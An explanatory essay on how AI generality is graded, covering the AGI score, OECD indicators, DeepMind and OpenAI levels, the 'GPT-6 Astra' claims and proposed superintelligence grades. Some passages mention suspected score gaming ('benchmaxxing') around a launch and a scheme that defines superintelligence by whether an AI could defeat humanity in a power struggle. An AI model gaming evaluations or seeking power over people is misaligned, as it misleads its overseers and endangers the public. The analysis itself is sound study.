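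Grading abilities separately raises the question of what counts as having one. Suppose an AI office assistant can't store anything new in its model, but writes notes to a file each evening and reads them each morning. If someone asks for the name of the woman it met yesterday, it answers correctly and so passes the AGI score's sample question on memory storage. One could say either that it remembers or that it compensates for being unable to remember.

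Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for strengths that hide a weakness elsewhere. Their main example is a model that holds a whole project in its context window, the text it can take in at once, because it has no lasting memory. They argue that this is expensive and fails on work that depends on weeks of accumulated experience. Another example is a model that searches the web because it can't reliably recall what it learned in training.

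Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, so testers may be unable to separate the model from the rest of the system. A score for the model alone also wouldn't reflect what customers use. But they acknowledge that tools can spoil a test. If a system looks up historical events online, a history quiz measures its ability to search rather than its knowledge of history. At a minimum, they want people in the human sample to have the same tools.

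A longer test would largely settle whether an AI assistant's notes can substitute for memory. If the notes are inadequate for a month of work, a month-long test will show it, and no one has to decide whether notes are "real" memory. If they are adequate, it is hard to see what practical difference the missing ability makes. The distinction between a system's own abilities and its tools matters more for diagnosis. A customer mostly needs to know whether a system fails, but an engineer who wants to know why it fails needs tests that isolate each ability.

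### Nine abilities in five levels

The OECD released a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators on June 3, 2025, after five years of work by more than 50 experts. The indicators describe in words five levels of each of nine abilities, including two physical ones, manipulation and robotic intelligence. According to CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*, Level 1 covers tasks widely considered solved, and Level 5 means real-world performance equivalent to a human's.

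A different group of experts wrote each scale and judged where AI stood on it. The OECD finalised the ratings in November 2024 and doesn't appear to have published new ones:

| Ability | Rating | Authors of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 for the most advanced language models | Graham, Graesser and Ribeiro |
| Social interaction | 2 for GPT-4o and for Sony's robot dog AIBO | Scassellati, Paiva and twelve others |
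| Problem solving | 2 for planning programs, between 1 and 3 for language models | Forbus and Kyllonen |
| Creativity | Up to 3 | Franceschelli and Musolesi |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 to 3 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Hernández-Orallo and Chen |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | Mostly 3 | Lebiere |
| Vision | 3 for the best robust systems | Fisher, Cohn and Lochhead |

CADE contrasts language with manipulation and robotic intelligence, where AI lagged behind.

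The evidence behind these numbers varies a lot. For vision, the authors examined 120 applications and found about half at Level 2, three at Level 4 and none at Level 5. They also rated 32 component skills, using the research literature, a survey of computer scientists, and ChatGPT's own answers. For knowledge, learning and memory, Lebiere analysed how systems work to determine what they could store and learn, and proposed measurements for the future.

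A single level can hide uneven abilities, just as a total score can. The OECD's social scale puts both GPT-4o and AIBO at Level 2, although GPT-4o has strong social memory but no body, while AIBO has a body but is worse at solving social problems. On the scale that combines memory and learning, language models reach Level 3 because of how much knowledge they store, even though systems at that level can't learn in real time. Hendrycks and colleagues grade the storage of new memories separately and give GPT-5 a zero for it.

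High performance doesn't guarantee a high level. The OECD describes logistics-planning programs as superhuman but puts them at Level 2 of its problem-solving scale, because someone has to define the problem for them precisely. The scale grades systems by the kind of problem they can handle, with messy everyday situations at the top, so it is closer to a measure of generality than of performance.

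Level 5 is meant to be human level, but the experts set it by very different standards of human ability. In vision, it means seeing as well as a person does. In creativity, the general population is at Level 4, and Level 5 requires work on a par with that of world-class creators, such as an internationally bestselling autobiography. In language, Level 5 includes learning any language on the fly from a small amount of data, which most linguists cannot do. In metacognition, the Level 5 example is an assistant that has to find a file whose name refers to an eclipse and email it to someone called Jason. None of the scales has a level above 5.

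The ratings are also dated. In 2024, the OECD's experts wrote that AI lacked theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and intend. A year later, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for it. Progress in AI probably explains part of the difference, and differences between the tests explain some of it too. The AGI score uses questions such as whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a sealed can are mouldy, while the OECD's scale involves judging when to interrupt a group of people.

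### What an average hides

The method used to combine ability scores into an overall grade can matter more than the scores themselves. The AGI score uses the arithmetic mean, so a system that scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth gets 90%, the same as a system that scores 90% on all ten. The first might be an assistant that forgets every conversation, and the second might be slightly weak at everything.

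The geometric mean, which Chojecki uses in a weighted form, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. It gives the all-rounder 90% again, but the first system 0%. Both are special cases of the generalised mean, in which $n$ is the number of abilities and $s_i$ is the score on each:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p = 1$ gives the arithmetic mean, letting $p$ approach 0 gives the geometric mean, and setting $p = -1$ gives the harmonic mean. The lower $p$ is, the less a strength can make up for a weakness, and as $p$ approaches $-\infty$, only the worst score counts.

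| Ten abilities | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% | 10% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 1% | 90.1% | 63% | 9% | 1% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the problem. In almost the same example, they say that a system with a 90% score and no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, but this comparison fits badly with their use of an arithmetic mean.

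Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes building a penalty for unevenness into the score. His measure averages the generalised mean over every $p$ from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 falls from an arithmetic mean of 58% to 24%. The current version of the AGI score gives 57% for GPT-5, slightly below the mean Fourati uses.

Fourati's motivation is sound, because a severe weakness can make other abilities useless, but his numbers are less convincing. GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage, so its geometric mean should also be zero, yet Fourati reports 16%. He replaces zeros with a tiny positive number so that the mean doesn't become zero, and the result depends on the number he chooses. The 16% matches a value of one millionth of full marks. A value a hundred times larger would give about 25%, and one a hundred times smaller about 10%. His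 overall measure depends much less on this choice and would still be about 22% with a true zero.

Small improvements near zero also have large effects on the geometric mean. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that is identical except for a memory storage score of 30%. That change would add three points to the AGI score but raise the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%. Even a storage score of 1% would raise the mean to about 39%, although such a system would hardly be more useful than one that remembers nothing.

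The penalty's effect also depends on where it is applied. When Fourati also uses geometric means within the domains, GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19% because it scored zero for adaptation. Its hearing score falls from 60% to nearly zero because it has no sense of rhythm or musical judgement. Many intelligent people would also score poorly by this method.

As evidence for his measure, Fourati notes that it gives GPT-5 24%, which is closer than 58% to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on that test. But percentages on different tests aren't in the same unit, and a model could double its ARC-AGI-2 score without gaining any ability to remember.

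Fourati's claim that a system without one of the ten abilities can't be general is hard to reconcile with people who lack one. A profoundly deaf person might score zero on auditory processing, which would make their geometric mean zero, an absurd measure of their intelligence. The arithmetic mean would lower their score by ten points or slightly more, which seems unfair but not absurd. Whether one ability can make up for another depends on the task. Deafness hardly affects writing software, while amnesia would ruin any project longer than a day, so no single value of $p$ is right for both cases.

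Averaging the OECD's levels would be worse, because they form an ordinal scale, whose steps needn't be equal. Suppose one system is at Level 3 in both language and social interaction, while another is at Level 5 in language and Level 1 in social interaction. Both average 3. Renumbering the levels as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 keeps their order but puts the second system ahead, 5.5 to 3. Numbering them 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7 puts the first ahead, 5 to 4. The level descriptions give no reason to consider one numbering more correct than another.

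The OECD has since used the indicators to build an "AI Capability Gap" index, which compares what current AI can do with what each occupation requires. If such an index subtracts one level from another, it treats the levels as evenly spaced, so small differences between occupations' scores may result from how the levels are numbered.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) doubt that a better average would help. They build on Susan Schneider's criticism of the usual picture, in which AI moves along a line from narrow skill to human level and then to superintelligence. In their view, this line is only an artificial construct.

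They understand intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in various environments. A system can be good at achieving one kind of goal in one environment and very bad at another, and there are a huge number of combinations of goals and environments. To rank two systems on a single scale, someone has to decide how to group these combinations and how much weight to give each group. They argue that for any Model X that gives a system a general intelligence score of 3.56, an about equally plausible Model Y will give a very different score.

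GPT-5's total score depends heavily on how the domains are weighted, and CHC theory doesn't determine which weights to use. GPT-5 averages about 97% on general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, and 40% on the other seven domains. The AGI score gives the first three a combined weight of 30%, which produces a total of 57%. Someone who thinks that knowledge and language matter most might give them 60%, which would raise the total to 74%. Someone who thinks that high scores in these domains mostly reflect a huge supply of training text might give them 10%, which would lower it to 46%.

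Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange" because it is unlike human intelligence, which they call "familiar". Evolution shaped both people and octopuses to find food and move around, but AI has a different origin and structure, so they expect its strengths and weaknesses to be unfamiliar. They also consider using humans as the standard for generality unprincipled. People are good at learning languages and bad at remembering long lists of numbers, and a test designed around human strengths will make people look general.

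A single score can be informative about a person because human abilities are correlated, but those correlations may not hold for a machine. A high score on an IQ test therefore doesn't show that a language model has the other abilities that tend to accompany high scores in people. Similarly, an image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has made an error that no person would make, but the error alone doesn't prove that it lacks intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that people lack it.

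A coarse ordering can be useful even though, as the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue, there is no uniquely correct line, and it needs much weaker assumptions. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains and higher in seven. No set of positive weights can reverse that order, so people who disagree about whether GPT-5 should score 46% or 74% can still agree that it is ahead. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

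This approach gives a partial order, meaning that some pairs of systems can be ranked and others can't. If two systems' scores in ten domains were unrelated, one would match or beat the other in every domain only about once in 500 comparisons. It should happen more often in practice, because research cited by Hendrycks and colleagues finds that many abilities of AI systems rise together with the computing power used to train them. Successive models from the same laboratory will often have a clear order, while close rivals from different laboratories may not. More detailed tests would also undo some apparent rankings, since a new model can be worse than its predecessor at some small thing.

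The ordering is weakest when comparing an AI with a person, which is the comparison that definitions of AGI depend on. Because the AGI score caps each domain at 100%, it seems to place a highly proficient adult above GPT-5 or level with it in every domain. If the scale gave credit for knowing more history and chemistry than any individual does, GPT-5 would be ahead on knowledge and the adult on memory, so neither would rank above the other. If a system came out ahead of people under every reasonable weighting of the domains, one could say it was ahead without choosing a weighting. As long as the result changes with the weighting, "human level" depends on which abilities someone needs.

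Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably stay better than AI at some things for as long as the two have different architectures, which would make it unlikely that an AI will beat people at virtually everything. Their argument about ranking doesn't establish this. A system could have a very uneven profile and still exceed the human level in its weakest ability, and it would then outrank people however the abilities were weighted.

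## Grading GPT-6 Astra on several scales

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. It is far more capable than the models originally graded on the main scales, and within days two prominent executives more or less declared it AGI. That makes it a good test of what the scales can settle.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

At the release briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, discussed whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said, "I think it might be about this model," and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) cites a Washington Post report in which Brockman left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified, then said, "I think we're there."

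He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and guessed that one of three models would cross most people's threshold for it: the previous model, Astra or the next one.

Three days after the release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted on X that "AGI has arrived". In the rest of the post, which Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* quotes in full, he named the Nvidia hardware that OpenAI used to train Astra, congratulated the team and announced that 400,000 more chips were on the way. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that on the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

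Neither man gave a definition when he made these claims, but both had given one before. Nvidia's definition was a system that passes professional certifications and standardised tests in many fields with top-tier scores. Brockman's, which R&D World reported earlier in 2026, was a system that is still uneven but can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer.

Brockman's definition is specific enough to check, at least roughly. OpenAI reports that Astra completes 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and scores 41.4% on AutomationBench. Those scores look too low to meet the standard of "almost any" task, but test designers pick hard tasks on purpose, so Astra could fail many of them and still manage nearly everything an ordinary user asks for.

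Brockman's colleagues didn't agree with him either. About a week before the briefing, according to 虎嗅网, Sam Altman told TIME that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, estimated that the company was 80% of the way there.

### One test, two scores

The most cited result came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The score therefore depends on both whether a player finishes and how many actions they take.

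ARC Prize set the human baseline by having about 500 members of the public play the games. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This is slightly stricter than comparing Astra with the median person, since it leaves out everyone who got stuck.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that determines what it can see, use and remember during a test.

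| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes from one turn to the next. The Provider Adapter uses two OpenAI-designed features. One preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and the other, "compaction", condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

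The adapter affects Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning does. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the comparable one because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many outlets, including The Next Web itself, compared Astra's 99.9% from a different harness with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard one. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement over Sol. Sol would also have scored higher with more than the minimal interface. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*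 (2026) reported in July that retained reasoning and compaction tripled the company's scores. A harness from Nvidia also took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, so Astra isn't the only model that can solve these games with the right software around it.

The choice of score is less obvious when comparing Astra with people. Human players don't forget the last turn, so the adapter is arguably closer to the conditions they played under, and ARC Prize uses it for its own comparison with people. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI, and it now accepts that Astra has passed people on this measure. But it also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. That requirement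 seems hard to defend if the aim is to match people, who would probably also do worse with nothing but their notes. It makes more sense as a test of how much of the work the model itself does.

ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra AGI, and the missing 37 points are not its main reason. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people deal with. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh similarly says that the test measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, and that the "general" in AGI probably means no single test will ever be enough. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop sees invention as the main remaining gap. Astra can pursue goals in an unfamiliar game, but there is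 no evidence that it can come up with new concepts or research programmes.

### Tests that Astra hasn't taken

A week after the release, the AGI Society, which has a research conference and journal on AGI, compared Astra's results more broadly, against decades of proposed tests. The society began by noting that there is no generally accepted test for AGI.

ARC Prize independently tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI published Astra's scores for mathematics, computer use, programming and professional work. The comparison relies on earlier GPT models for the imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and for the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a machine can create something that its designers can't explain from its design. Researchers have proposed testing other abilities, but nobody has evaluated Astra on them.

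Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would treat success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. Another proposal, the Coffee Test, traditionally requires a machine to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. Astra would need a robot to take this test, whereas DeepMind's levels exclude physical tasks.

The AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with another system's work. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it.

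OpenAI's own figures also warrant some caution. The Next Web reports that a Fortune journalist compared archived copies of the launch post and found that five of the figures had changed after publication. For example, Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy suspect "benchmaxxing", which means repeating a test under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI replied that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. Changes of two or three points wouldn't alter Astra's grade on any of the main scales, though the choice of harness might.

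### On DeepMind's levels

Nobody appears to have published a grade for Astra on DeepMind's levels, OpenAI's stages or the AGI score, so the grades suggested here are unofficial estimates.

Grading Astra on DeepMind's levels requires a wide list of cognitive tasks, results from adults skilled at each one, and agreement on what share of tasks counts as "most". Almost none of this exists. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest because its human baseline is a median, but it covers only one kind of task. If the people who completed one of its levels count as skilled at it, Astra in the adapter is at least Competent on 96% of those levels.

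Most of the other results can't be converted into a level. Astra's score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 is the share of tasks it completed, while a level is based on a percentile, the share of people it outperformed. Astra would be above the median office worker if that worker completed 60% of the same tasks, but below if they completed 85%.

Specialists' impressions help a little. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, says that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself but does it faster. This suggests that, speed aside, Astra isn't Superhuman at his kind of work. It doesn't show that Astra is Competent, because he didn't say it can do everything he can.

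This evidence supports an unofficial grade of Emerging, the same as ChatGPT's in 2023. Competent seems quite likely if "most" means a bare majority of tasks, but no one has done the comparisons with skilled adults needed to establish it. Under a 90% rule, Competent is much less likely, since Astra would have to match the median practitioner even at tasks like learning an office's procedures over a month. Such different models share a grade partly because Emerging covers everything between an unskilled person and the median skilled adult, and partly because a system can't move up without evidence.

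### On OpenAI's stages

Grading Astra on the five stages takes less evidence, because most of them set no standard of quality. Astra can hold a conversation, so it meets Level 1. Its score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, is strong evidence that it meets Level 2, human-level problem solving.

Whether Astra reaches Level 3, agents, depends on how the level is worded. OpenAI's internal document only requires taking actions, which Astra does when it operates ordinary software. Bloomberg's version requires an agent to work for several days on a user's behalf. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor with early access to Astra, says it can do this. His example, which 虎嗅网 describes, is a walk-through model of the Library of Alexandria around 250 BC, with readable scrolls and competing theories of the library's decline. Astra had to combine programming,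 historical research and design to make it. But almost all the favourable examples come from people with early access or business ties to OpenAI. At OpenAI itself, a person had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

A demonstration by OpenAI suggests that running longer unattended doesn't always make an agent better. Asked to build a website for someone changing careers, the previous model worked for over 13 minutes and delivered a finished site, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. The older model would score higher on Chojecki's measure of autonomy, which counts uninterrupted actions. Astra's question counts in its favour on DeepMind's scale, because the highest level of autonomy there assumes that an AI consults people at the right times.

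Axios reports that Astra helped improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers. That is enough to meet Level 4's description, "AI that can aid in invention", but not to show that Astra can innovate by itself. There is no good evidence for Level 5. The closest case in 虎嗅网 is an AI-managed shop in San Francisco that lost $62,000 in its first four months. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave without scrutiny. The shop opened well before Astra came out, so its losses don't show how well Astra would have run it.

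Unofficially, Astra is at Level 4 on the five-level scale by the document's wording, but only at Level 2 by Bloomberg's. It has a plausible claim to Level 3 under Bloomberg's wording, which outsiders haven't been able to check.

### On the AGI score

Astra has no official score on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, which requires tests in ten domains, but public results suggest where it might improve on GPT-5's 57%. GPT-5 got no credit for adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback. Judging by its results on ARC-AGI-3, which tests much the same skill, Astra would probably earn some of the three points that GPT-5 missed in reasoning. It may also earn some of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, but probably not all of them. The Next Web reports that Astra's hallucination rate was 51% on a knowledge test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, down from its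 predecessor's 92% but still very high.

The largest uncertainty is memory storage, worth ten points. Astra keeps notes while it plays a game, but the learning "dies with the run", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* puts it. If Astra scores zero on memory storage, as GPT-5 did, its total can't exceed 90%. If it has also kept all of GPT-5's points, its unofficial score is between 57% and 90%. That range is too wide to be a useful grade, but it is enough to rule out AGI on this definition.

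Brockman would presumably reject the zero. When Stratechery's interviewer asked whether AGI requires a model that learns continuously, he said it was a detail whether memory sits in the model's weights or in a scratchpad. He cared more about whether the system learns from its user and adapts, and he was impressed by how far writing things down had taken the models. Hendrycks and colleagues would call this use of written notes a contortion. Nobody seems to have published a test of Astra long enough to show who is right.

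### Grades from other scales

A few commentators published grades on their own scales. The consultancy Forrester described four stages of AGI in August 2025, and it places Astra at the first, "competent". Forrester deserves credit for fixing its criteria a year in advance, since many people chose theirs after seeing the results. But the name is misleading next to DeepMind's, because Forrester's competent AGI works within a specific domain under close supervision, and DeepMind's researchers might not call that general at all.

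Forrester's evidence is also weaker than it appears. Forrester credits Astra with building tools because Astra wrote its own software libraries while playing ARC-AGI-3. Astra did this in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it run code. ARC Prize attributes results from that harness to the model and its tools combined, and notes that the human players had no such tools, or even a scratch pad.

Bauschard calls Astra "proto-AGI". He finds a major advance in computer use and rapid learning, but no evidence that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which OpenAI's charter requires of AGI. Mondaq's *Special Edition* divides AGI into four ascending thresholds. It judges that AI has met the first, reasoning and combining knowledge, but is a long way from the second, acting effectively in the world. The third is having an inner self. The article concedes that there is no direct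 test for this, so a system could remain at the second threshold however capable it became.

### The sceptics and their critics

The sceptics mostly accept that Astra is an advance. Marcus called it "pretty impressive" in a post that gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*. He felt vindicated, because he has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and Astra builds something like them. During the games it invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans. He objected instead to Huang's post, which he said contained "no evidence and no definitions".

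Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus co-authored the AGI score, but in answering Huang he cited the ten tasks from his proposal with Brundage, and Forrester thinks several of them look more like superintelligence. The complaint has some merit, since critics who keep raising the standard can never be proved wrong. But it doesn't much strengthen the case for Astra, because nobody has shown that Astra meets the older standard either.

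Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would read far less than a person and still learn and reason much better, a standard of efficiency that no human meets. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, by contrast, thinks the first large language models were already general because they could attempt an open-ended range of tasks, and he treats how well they do those tasks as a separate matter. These positions needn't conflict on DeepMind's levels. A system can be general at the Emerging level, which is roughly what Agüera y Arcas claims, and still fall far short of Bach's standard.

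### Newer models by late November

By mid-November, Astra was no longer the strongest public model on some measures. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's overall index with 65, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In the user votes that ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports, Astra came fifth for building web pages and wasn't in the top ten overall. These rankings compare models with each other, so they don't change how any model grades against people. Astra keeps its unofficial placements, and the newer models appear to lack the same evidence. Outsiders also can't grade unreleased systems, and TRT Haber's *Anthropic ve OpenAI, henüz yayımlamadıkları çok daha gelişmiş yapay zeka sistemlerine sahip* relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI have models well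 beyond their public ones.

Meanwhile, the debate shifted to superintelligence. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Two days later, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. He named no model and offered no specific evidence in his post, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was more careful, saying in Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) that it "is arriving" and that people's decisions over the next year will matter a great deal.

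The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied to Musk that there is still no Level 5 self-driving car, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* quotes three replies from other users. One said the 17-year-old had also had 17 years of training. Another said superhuman self-driving cars were already carrying passengers. A third admitted mocking ChatGPT in 2024 for miscounting the R's in "strawberry", and said LeCun now sounded the same.

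The reply about self-driving cars is right about performance, at least for Waymo's cars compared with average drivers on the roads they use. But LeCun is right about generality, since Level 5 requires driving nearly everywhere a person can. Musk's claim requires both performance and generality, and the Riemann proof, even if it holds up, is evidence of extraordinary performance in only one field.

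## Proposed grades above human level

The word "superintelligence" doesn't indicate how far a system surpasses people, even if Musk was right that such a system existed. DeepMind's Level 5 has the same limitation, because its percentile scale stops at 100% of people. A scale that continues past that point needs another measure, such as how fast a system works or how many people it would take to match it.

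Two hypothetical systems make the proposals easier to compare. The fast system is as good as a leading specialist in every field and works 1,000 times faster, so it finishes a 2,000-hour year of work in two hours. The slow system takes twice as long as a typical person to do ordinary work, but in every field it can solve problems that no group of people could. Most people would probably call both superhuman, but it is much less obvious which should rank higher.

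### Speed, numbers and quality

Nick Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, a speed superintelligence does what a person does, but faster. A collective superintelligence is many smaller intellects working together, and it is especially good at tasks that divide into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice.

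The fast system is a clear case of speed superintelligence. By switching between 1,000 jobs, it could also do the work of 1,000 specialists working at normal speed. But 1,000 specialists can't finish a proof 1,000 times sooner if each step depends on the one before. They may also be too few to count as a collective superintelligence. Leo and Pablo explain in *Collective superintelligence* that Bostrom requires overall performance that vastly outstrips any current cognitive system across many very general domains. If a large company counts as a cognitive system, 1,000 specialists fall well short.

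By the reading guide's summary, the slow system is a quality superintelligence. However, Pablo and Leo add in *Quality superintelligence* that the system must be at least as fast as a typical human mind. On that wording, the slow system could cure a disease that no one else could cure and still miss the grade because it fills in forms more slowly than a typical person. Calling it slow at curing the disease would also be odd, since people would never have found a cure.

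Speed may be a poor substitute for quality in practice, even though a person with a pencil and unlimited time can carry out the steps of any computer program. A machine that performs a quadrillion steps per second does as much in one second as a person doing one step per second would do in about 32 million years. A system working by hand a thousand times faster than that person would still need about 32,000 years. It would also need the program, which no specialist may be able to write.

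Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) are kinds and not grades, so they don't rank a slow system above or below a fast one. They do suggest what one might measure within each kind. Speed has a natural unit, and one can at least count the members of a collective, but there is no obvious unit for quality, which is probably the form people most want to grade.

### Power and collective expertise

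The "four phases" scheme divides AGI into below-human, human-level, moderately superhuman and superintelligent systems, with blurry borders between them. A system is moderately superhuman once people regularly see it do things that no human they know of could have done. Humanity would have roughly even chances against such a system in a struggle for power. A system is superintelligent if it would win such a struggle against all of humanity.

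The slow system is at least moderately superhuman. The fast system is harder to place, because a specialist could have written any single page of its textbook, but no specialist could have written the whole book in one morning.

If a system counts as superintelligent when it could defeat humanity, its grade depends on more than its abilities. A single copy of a fast system on a computer that someone can unplug might lose, while a million copies with control of factories might win. A country could lower a system's grade by securing its power grid and laboratories, without anyone changing the system. This is a reasonable way to think about danger, which does depend on defences. But the only decisive test would be the struggle itself, so a grader would have to guess the outcome from narrower tests, such as tests of hacking or persuasion.

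The physicist Anthony Aguirre compares AI with the combined expertise of many people. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, he starts with "human-competitive" systems, which perform tasks at an average human level, and "expert-competitive" ones, which do most tasks as well as experts but have limited autonomy. His next grade, "full AGI", requires a system to do roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level by itself. No human can do this, though a large group of top experts could. Superintelligence outperforms even collective human expertise.

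Aguirre's chapter describes superintelligence in two ways, which give different results for the imagined systems. In his table of definitions, a superintelligence can be ahead in generality, quality, speed or other measures, so the fast system could qualify through speed and the slow one through quality. His "bare baseline" is many AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, that run at 100 times human speed and coordinate extremely well. Neither system meets this baseline, because the fast one runs at ten times the required speed but only equals the top expert, and the slow one isn't fast enough. The table lets strength in one measure make up for weakness in another, while the baseline requires both speed and quality.

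### Tens of thousands of experts for ten years

"Collective human expertise" could mean a hospital's staff or everyone alive. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, specify the size of the group. Their paper, which came out of Google DeepMind in June 2026, places machine intelligence on a continuum with three milestones:

| Milestone | Standard |
|---|---|
| AGI | Median human level on most cognitive tasks, the same as Competent AGI on DeepMind's earlier levels |
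| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Better than large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks |
| Universal AI | The theoretical maximum, which real systems can only approximate |

The proposed standard for ASI is an imagined group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. An ASI has to outperform such groups reliably and take perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, since otherwise they could build an ASI first and let it solve the problem. The fixed date also keeps a system from losing its grade when people later get better tools, which could happen under DeepMind's earlier levels.

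Whether either imagined system qualifies depends heavily on how many copies are running. Suppose the group's 20,000 experts put in 200,000 working years over the decade. One copy of the fast system, running day and night, does about 4,400 working years of labour in a year, so 46 copies could match the experts' decade of labour in one year. The slow system would need about 91,000 copies to do the same amount of routine work in a year. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies, so both numbers are allowed. The calculation is rough, because few problems divide so neatly and equal labour doesn't guarantee a better result. Still, the grade can depend on the computing budget as much as on the model, which supports Majumdar's insistence on stating the budget.

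Some work can't go ten times faster, whoever does it, such as a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. Genewein and colleagues list such delays among the limits on any ASI. The phrase "virtually all tasks" presumably allows for these cases.

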